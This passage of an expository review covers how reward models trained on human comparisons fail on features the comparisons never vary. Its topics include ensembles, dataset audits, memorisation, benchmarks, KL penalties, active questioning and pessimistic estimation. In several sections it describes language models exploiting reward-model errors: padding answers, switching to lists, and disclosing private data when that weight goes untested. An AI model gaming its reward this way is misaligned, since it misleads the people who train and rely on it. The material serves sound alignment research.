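If equally accurate models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues scored each answer with an ensemble of five reward models, using the average or a more cautious combination of their scores. A median or minimum means little if each model has its own free constant for each prompt, so they first added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

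When the researchers used the largest reward models to choose among summaries, a single model's choices beat the starting language model's output 85.3% of the time on average. The choices of an ensemble from one pretraining run won 87.3% of the time, and those of an ensemble from five pretraining runs won 90% of the time. One of the automated judges was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A second judge without that training found more cases where reinforcement learning made the output worse.

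Ensembles can't remove a mistake that all their members make. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A third group of reward models, trained to judge factual accuracy, led to summaries with fewer numbers.

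In the summaries, raters again saw a feature over only part of its range. The lists are harder to interpret. They were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so they had no overall advantage, but some pairs may still have tested the feature by setting a list against a paragraph. Lists may also have stood in for something else the models rewarded, such as organisation. Because the models agreed about lists, a developer who treats agreement as a sign of safety would have missed the problem.

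### What the comparisons can measure

A developer can examine the comparisons instead of testing the reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the relevant feature differs within some of its pairs.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features from these differences. About four of them are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

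On average across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance at predicting preferences. For 5,000 comparisons, people also explained their preferences in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The datasets differ widely in what they can measure. Two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction for starting conversations. PRISM took answers from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment asked one language model for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as whether an answer recommends eco-friendly options. A developer can therefore check what a dataset will measure before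 paying anyone to label it.

Raters also disagree across datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that engage with violent or illegal requests win 14 percentage points less often, while in LMArena, a public chatbot arena, refusals win 31 points less often. Training a reward model on both datasets gives it contradictory evidence about refusing. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which the preference against refusals favoured harmful answers, safety on a standard benchmark improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

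This kind of audit can't detect a feature that never differs between the compared responses, because the autoencoder learns only from differences that occur. Someone therefore has to compare its list with the features that matter when the reward model is used. The audit may also miss rare features. Every example in the paper's main table occurs in at least 4% of its dataset. The regression controls only for length, so a feature's estimated effect may reflect the effect of another feature correlated with it.

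*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can expose annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their features outperform this approach.

Other researchers look inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model that computes its score from sparse features, and uses a language model to describe the texts that activate each feature. One feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer could learn from these descriptions that the reward model represents privacy, but not whether any comparison tested the weight on that feature.

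Labels chosen in advance have the same limitation. Some reward models produce separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, but the labels describe only what the developers meant to measure. If safe answers in the data are usually also helpful, both scores may track the same thing.

### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova used PRISM and Community Alignment to study which pairs a reward model memorises and which it predicts from a general rule. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. If both groups predict the rater's choice well, the models have probably learned a rule that covers the pair. If only the 20 do, they have memorised it.

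In PRISM, the reward models' performance depended most on which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but could distinguish them by style. They did especially badly on unseen pairs in which the rater had rejected an answer from a usually popular language model. The shortcut of favouring popular models' styles barely lowers the score on a held-out test with answers from the same 21 language models, because the popular ones do win more often.

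Similarly, the reward models relied on length and compliance more for unseen pairs than for training pairs. They generalised well when the rater had chosen the longer or more compliant answer, but had to memorise the cases in which the rater chose a brief answer or a refusal. Length and compliance vary within pairs, so strictly speaking the data does test them. But as in the example of sources and length, the exceptions are too few for the model to learn which feature matters.

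In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from the least educated group of users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in their English or choice of topics. But almost all of the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the researchers conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was built.

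They also argue that reward models memorise easy pairs, where raters strongly preferred one answer, when memorisation would be more useful on difficult pairs. The PRISM evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the training objective used the strength of each preference, which would itself raise performance on easy pairs. Community Alignment shows the same pattern without that complication.

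All these results are associations, and each estimate for unseen pairs is based on only five models. A smaller experiment with a larger base model led to the same conclusions. The advice that developers hold out whole groups of users, or all the answers from some language models, is sensible in any case, because randomly chosen held-out pairs share the quirks of the training set.

### Does a public benchmark do better?

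Public benchmarks test reward models on comparisons from outside their training data. The best known is RewardBench. It and its successor use pairs or sets of answers of known quality. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models agree with the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% of the time on its successor.

The paper argues that this success hides oversensitivity. A reward model can separate good answers from bad ones and still score equally good answers very differently, like the padded and short answers in the example of sources and length. A benchmark that always pairs a good answer with a bad one doesn't test for this, but a language model in training can raise its score by padding every answer.

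The evidence that benchmark accuracy predicts a language model's quality varies with how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, it calls high accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

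*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. Its experiments treated one reward model as the truth and tested how well the accuracy of several others predicted which would train the best language model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the quality of the resulting language model. Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor, especially when the measure accounted for how harmful each error would be. Developers can therefore improve a test by matching it to the intended use, but matching prompts won't show how a reward model treats a feature if the sampled answers never vary in it.

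### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

If errors appear when behaviour moves away from the data, a natural reply is to limit how far it moves. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the trained language model and its starting version. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Christian and colleagues also use:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ)

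In the running example, let the starting model give correct answers half the time and disclose private data 1% of the time, with all three features independent. The reward model has the right weight of 2 on correctness and a wrong weight of +3 on disclosure. The formula then gives these results:

| Penalty strength λ | Correct answers (50% at the start) | Answers that disclose private data (1% at the start) |
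|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 | 88% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 80% |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits the improvement, because it restrains all features whether or not their weights are right. It does prevent anything the starting model never does, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. It also makes small errors in the weights nearly harmless. With a disclosure weight of 0.4 and λ equal to 1, only 1.5% of answers disclose anything.

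Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the penalty measures distance from the starting language model, while the comparisons often contain answers from some other model. The starting model may then already write answers unlike any that raters compared, so staying close to it won't keep training within the data. They still found the penalty useful alongside ensembles, which gave higher rewards at the same distance from the starting model. Fluri and colleagues show that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret when training includes such a penalty.

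Tien and colleagues tried directly penalising distance from the comparison data. They trained a classifier to distinguish behaviour in the reward model's training data from that of a trained policy, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four multiples they tried helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy could now exploit errors in the classifier as well. They trained the classifier only once and then left it fixed, and they think other versions of the idea could succeed.

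### Asking about the new behaviour

The other reply is to collect fresh comparisons as behaviour changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In theory this should work well, because once the language model starts to disclose private data, raters will see pairs that differ in disclosure. If the true weight on disclosure is −3, they will reject the disclosing answer 95% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal, so ten such pairs would leave little doubt about the weight's sign.

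If the language model has come to disclose private data in every answer, comparing its new answers with one another can't show how raters value disclosure, because the difference in disclosure is again zero. Raters need to compare the new answers with older ones that don't disclose private data.

In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and then continued training the reward model and the policy. The labels again came from the true reward. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

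They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it doesn't show why the method failed. Each round continued training a reward model that was already wrong and added the new pairs to a large set of old ones. The policy may also have moved from one overvalued feature to the next as the comparisons corrected each one. Running more rounds, or retraining the reward model from scratch each round, might have worked better.

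Even a successful version would test only the features that vary in the behaviour raters see, and only if raters notice the difference. If a language model has no private data to disclose during training, raters will see no disclosing answers to reject. The reward model's weight on disclosure then keeps its initial value, and the first evidence about it comes after release.

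## What settles the untested features?

A developer can look for evidence about untested features before release. The first step is a calculation that shows which predictions the comparisons support.

### Checking a new pair

The uncertainty in a predicted score difference depends on how much the compared pairs varied in the same direction. The matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons, measures that variation. If a developer has equal numbers of the six possible pairs in the running example, the diagonal entries of Σ are 2/3 for correctness, 2/3 for brevity and 0 for disclosure, and all other entries are 0.

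Let the developer start with a normal prior in which each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each comparison between evenly matched options adds ¼ΔΔᵀ to the precision of the weights (the inverse of their covariance matrix), because p(1 − p) is then ¼. After n comparisons, the variance of the score difference for a new pair is about:

λ Δᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where λ = 4/n and I is the identity matrix

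For the correct, long answer against the wrong, brief one, Δ is (1, −1, 0) and the formula gives 2λ / (2/3 + λ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a correct answer that discloses private data against a wrong one that doesn't, Δ is (1, 0, 1). The variance is then λ / (2/3 + λ) + 1, and the 1 stays there at every sample size. The square roots of these variances are the standard deviations:

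| Pair | No comparisons | 600 comparisons | 60,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long against wrong and brief | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Correct but disclosing against wrong and not disclosing | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The example's pairs aren't evenly matched, so the first pair's figure after 600 comparisons should be nearer 0.18, but the contrast between the rows is the same. The calculation doesn't use the raters' votes, so a developer can run it on a planned dataset before paying anyone.

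The remaining 1.00 comes entirely from the prior, so it shouldn't be read as a margin of error. For the second pair, the developer would predict a score difference of 2, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 4, but the true difference is −1. The check does show that more comparisons of the same kind won't narrow the interval.

A developer can apply the formula to a neural network by treating the inputs of the final layer as fixed features. For the case where training also changes those features, Zhu and colleagues replace each difference vector with the difference between the gradients of the two scores. Their error bound then contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

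### Finding what a teacher neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for neglected features in demonstrations instead of comparisons. In a demonstration, a person shows a robot how to do a task. In the paper's main example, a person guides a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. Someone who is careful to keep the cup upright will do so in every demonstration, but if they aren't thinking about the laptop, the cup's distance from it will vary widely.

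To decide how much variation counts as large, the researchers simulate robots that take a feature into account and robots that don't, and record the variance in each case. Suppose the distance to the laptop typically has a standard deviation of 5 cm when people attend to it and 10 cm when they don't, and in ten demonstrations it is 9 cm. If sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, as they roughly did in the simulations, this result is about 110 times as probable if the person ignored the laptop than if they attended to it. A standard deviation of 6 cm would be about 4 times as probable if the person attended to it.

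The method treats detection as Bayesian model selection, where each hypothesis is a set of neglected features. It multiplies the likelihoods for the individual features to get the likelihood of each set, combines this with a prior, and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets, but 20 would give over a million, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

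High variance could still mean either that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they care but were concentrating on the cup. In this model, attention multiplies the feature's weight, so the demonstrations reveal only the product, as votes do in Xing's analysis of overlooked differences. The robot therefore names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

In simulations, these requests recovered the true reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features, though the advantage varied between features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. Without guidance, the new demonstrations made it worse by 0.018. The gain is small, and because the robot always named the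 right feature, the study did not test whether it could detect which feature had been neglected, only whether naming it helped.

This test doesn't carry over to comparisons, where variance means almost the opposite. The teacher controls what happens in a demonstration, so a wide spread in a feature suggests that the teacher ignored it. In a comparison, someone else has chosen the options, and a wide spread of differences in a feature makes it possible to infer its weight from the raters' choices. Low variance can also mislead in demonstrations. If the laptop always stood in a far corner of the table, every demonstration would stay well away from it, and the test could wrongly suggest that the teacher was taking care to avoid it.

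### Choosing the next question

Comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations, but a badly chosen one provides no information. Active learning methods choose the comparison that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Suppose a developer already knows that the weights on correctness and brevity are 2 and 0.5, and thinks the disclosure weight is equally likely to be −3, 0 or +3. For each possible question, the developer works out the probability of the answer under each of the three weights. The expected information, in bits, is:

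H(average probability) − average of H(probability), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures how unpredictable a two-way choice is, from 0 when the result is certain to 1 when both results are equally likely. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the weight, because raters are noisy.

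| Question | First answer preferred if the weight is −3, 0 or +3 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and long, or wrong and brief? | 82%, 82%, 82% | 0 bits |
| Correct but disclosing, or wrong and not disclosing? | 27%, 88%, 99% | 0.39 bits |
| Disclosing, or not disclosing but otherwise identical? | 5%, 50%, 95% | 0.48 bits |

For the third question, the average probability is 50%, so the first term is 1. The three values of H are 0.28, 1 and 0.28, which average 0.52, so the difference is 0.48. An unpredictable choice alone doesn't make a question informative. Raters would also split evenly between two equally good answers that both keep private data private, but that question would provide no information because all three weights predict the even split.

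The developer asks the third question, and the rater picks the answer that doesn't disclose anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weight is −3 rises from 33% to 64%, and the probability that it is +3 falls to 3%. The best next question is now a choice between a correct, long answer that discloses private data and a wrong, brief one that doesn't. It would provide about 0.31 bits, compared with 0.26 for repeating the third question, because most of the remaining doubt is between −3 and 0, and those weights predict opposite winners.

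A handful of such questions can replace the thousands of ordinary comparisons that a rare feature would require. But someone has to produce the answer that discloses personal details, for example by writing one with invented details.

### Starting from the right kind of ignorance

The calculation depends on what the developer believes before the first question. If poor demonstrations have left a robot with a confident but wrong estimate of a weight, the formula assigns little value to questions about that weight.

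In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up to their work on demonstrations, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the prior before asking any questions. They fit a normal distribution to the weights that the demonstrations support, then adjust it separately for three groups of features. For well-taught features, they keep the estimates and their uncertainty. For neglected features, they discard the demonstrations' estimates and make the prior flat, within an overall limit on the length of the weight vector. For features that a language model judges irrelevant, they concentrate the prior near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual formula selects questions about them.

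They tested this on a simulated robot arm in two scenes, one with a stove and one with a cup of coffee. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Performance was measured by the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

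A version that corrected only the irrelevant features gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. But if the method mislabels a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate, and the robot performs worse until new answers replace it.

In simulations with one neglected feature, telling the rater which feature to consider helped for the first few questions, and then performance declined. With two neglected features, it made little difference. With the same instruction but no correction to the prior, performance levelled off below that of standard active learning in every setting.

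The decline happens because the simulated rater obeys the instruction and ignores every other feature. The answers show how the rater feels about the neglected feature, but not how to weigh it against the rest. As the neglected feature's estimated weight grows, the limit on the length of the weight vector forces the other weights to shrink, although no answer supported that change.

The disclosure example has a similar problem. A rater who looks only at disclosure rejects the disclosing answer 95% of the time if the weight is −3 and 99.8% of the time if it is −6. Those rates are hard to tell apart. If the disclosing answer is also correct and the rater considers both features, the rater chooses it 27% of the time under the first weight and 2% under the second.

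Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks in the coffee scene, under each combination of prior and instruction. The informed prior and the instruction each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Each task had a single neglected feature, the condition in which the simulated raters' answers had stopped helping. That decline didn't appear with real people, perhaps because they kept the other features in mind despite the instruction, or because ten questions were too few to show it. One participant reported not knowing how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't tested when or how far to widen it.

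The study also made the problem easier than it is in practice. The researchers told participants what to value and gave the method the correct list of neglected features. They showed simulated trajectories because arbitrary movements by a real arm could be dangerous, and filtering out the unsafe ones would have removed the bad options. They cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, who argue that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate the behaviour people reject.

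### Asking which features mattered

Another way to get more from each comparison is to ask the rater for a reason. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people which option they prefer, which option is better on each feature, and which features mattered. If someone doesn't mention a feature, the method assumes it was irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the two options' values for that feature and keeping the same winner.

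Swapping the values of a feature the rater didn't mention can separate features that always move together. In the earlier example, the answer with more sources was always longer, so the comparisons determined only the sum of the two weights. Suppose the rater prefers the longer answer and mentions only its sources. Swapping the lengths creates a pair in which the shorter answer has more sources and is still preferred. The difference vector for this pair is (1, −1), which together with the original (1, 1) determines both weights.

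The swapped pairs are reliable evidence only if the features raters don't mention have no effect on their choices. Suppose the true weights are 1.5 on sources and 0.5 on length, so raters prefer the longer, better-sourced answer 88% of the time. If they mention only sources, the pairs made by swapping length are assigned the same 88%, when the actual rate would be 73%, and the fitted weights become 2 and 0. The number of swapped pairs is also a problem. When a rater mentions one of six features, swapping the other five in every combination produces up to 31 artificial comparisons, and a developer who counts them as independent votes will be far too confident.

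Peng and colleagues tested the method on choices between mushrooms with six features and between flights with eight. Learning simulated preferences took fewer examples with this method than with ordinary comparisons, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six mushroom features mattered. For the flights, they used real people's written descriptions, which GPT-4 converted into a list of relevant features.

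They also recruited 36 people, 12 for each kind of question, and gave them reward functions to apply to mushrooms. The answers again produced better reward models than plain comparisons. People who gave reasons didn't take significantly longer than those who made plain comparisons. The group that judged individual features without giving reasons did take longer, although it had less to do than the group that also gave reasons. With groups this small, differences between the participants could easily explain that.

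The method assumes that the total reward is a sum of rewards for separate features, and that someone can swap one feature without changing the others. Swapping the colours of two mushrooms in a table is easy, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to do the same with text, such as making an answer shorter while keeping its sources, tone and accuracy.

Later work has moved some of the effort from the person to the machine. MAPLE, a 2025 system by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, uses language models to select questions and make them easier to answer. With Merker and colleagues' instructions, the robot rather than the person names the feature, and the person only has to choose.

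### Acting while a weight is still unknown

Some weights will still be uncertain when a developer has to use the model. Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic estimator, which scores each option at the low end of the range consistent with the comparisons.

It starts from a bound on the error in the fitted weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights θ* satisfy:

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ R, where R = C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

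Here d is the number of features, B limits the length of the weight vector, γ is a lower limit on p(1 − p), and C is a constant. The weights that satisfy the bound form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in well-tested directions and long in untested ones. For a single prompt, the lowest score that any of these weights gives to an option with features φ is:

θ̂ · (φ − v) − R √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

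The reference vector v is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between options. Without it, the penalty could be very large even for an option that raters had often compared with another. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data.

Their four-action example shows how the ordinary estimate fails. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9, although no action has the third feature. Suppose raters compare A with B 9,999 times and B with C once. B is worse than C but has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limits on the weights allow. The table shows the resulting scores, using C as the reference and setting R to 0.03 for illustration:

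| Action | Features | True reward | Ordinary score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.64 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The ordinary estimate picks A at least 27% of the time and loses 1 compared with D, the best action, when it does. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, well above the 0.1 in the theorem. The pessimistic estimate picks D, because thousands of comparisons test the second weight and only one tests the first. With a larger R it might pick C, for a loss of 0.1.

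More comparisons don't correct the ordinary estimate because the example includes exactly one comparison of B with C, however large the dataset. If 1% of the comparisons were between B and C, the estimate would eventually become accurate.

Pessimism requires the comparisons to cover the best policy, but not every policy. In the running example, a correct, brief answer that discloses private data scores 2.9 if the disclosure weight has stayed at its random starting value of 0.4. Subtracting two standard deviations, as computed in the uncertainty check relative to a wrong, long answer, lowers that to 0.9. The same answer without the disclosure falls only from 2.5 to 2.47, so it ranks higher. But the penalty must be large enough for the weights that could occur. If the disclosure weight were +3 instead, the disclosing answer would score 5.5 and would still rank higher after losing 2.

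If the best option depends on an untested feature, caution makes a system less likely to choose it. Suppose no answer in the dataset warned about a dangerous combination of medicines. A pessimistic developer's system would penalise the first answer to include such a warning, just as it penalises disclosure, and more comparisons between answers without the warning would not remove the penalty.

The algorithm also assumes known, fixed features, and developers may not be able to run it directly on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model as a practical substitute.

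### What disagreement between models can reveal

With large networks, developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. This can work well for an untested weight. If each model in the running example starts with a different random disclosure weight, training will leave those weights unchanged, and the models will give different scores to every answer that discloses private data.

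But weight decay would shrink all those weights to zero, and models built on the same pretrained network may inherit similar scores. In either case, the models would agree without any evidence from raters.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general limit for reward models and language-model judges. Suppose every judge scores padded answers one point too high. The judges would give the same scores if they were accurate and padding made answers one point better. No calculation from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues had found shared errors in practice, including the preference for lists.

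Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges are as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and even a million are no more informative than two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were as informative as about 1.5 independent ones. That figure could be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and random errors in its scores look like an error that all four judges share.

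Another audit used maths problems, whose final answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using all five judges raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

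Choosing questions by disagreement has also had disappointing results for language reward models. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving's 2022 finding that it did no better than choosing comparisons at random, and that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Afrin and Shihab's own pilot experiment was too small to confirm or refute this. In robotics, the gains from actively choosing questions came from tasks with at most eight named features, and there is little reason to expect gains that large when a network has thousands of unnamed ones.

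Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an answer key or fresh human judgements. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that combines two outside measures of quality and holds if the measures' errors are unrelated. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

### A feature that nobody listed

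All the calculations with named features assume that the missing feature is already on the list. If the developer's model has only correctness and brevity, the difference vector for the correct, disclosing answer against the wrong, non-disclosing one becomes (1, 0). After 60,000 comparisons, the uncertainty check gives a standard deviation of 0.01, so the developer is almost certain of a prediction that favours the wrong answer.

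The other methods also fail if the model has no disclosure feature. The most informative question in the earlier table compared two answers that differed only in disclosure. Without that feature, the question's difference vector is zero, so its expected information is 0 bits. A pessimistic estimator would subtract almost nothing from the disclosing answer's score, and a prior can't be flat on the disclosure weight because the model has no such weight.

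Merker and colleagues take a list of candidate features as given in both of their methods. They note that the list can come from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model that reads a description of the task. A language model would probably include privacy in a list of what matters in a chatbot's answers, but it could also remove an unusual feature that a particular person cares about, because it keeps what a typical person would consider necessary.

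Raters' explanations could add features to the list. A rater who rejects an answer "because it gives away her address" has named a feature that the developer may have missed. In Peng and colleagues' flight experiment, GPT-4 matched each description to eight existing features, so it could not add a ninth. A developer could instead collect the reasons that match no existing feature and treat them as candidate features.

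A neural reward model has a partial advantage here, because its internal representation may capture disclosure even though nobody named it as a feature. The uncertainty check on the final layer could then flag a disclosing answer as unlike the compared pairs. But it might also flag many harmless answers, because a representation with thousands of dimensions will usually have some directions that the comparisons barely test, even for familiar kinds of answers.
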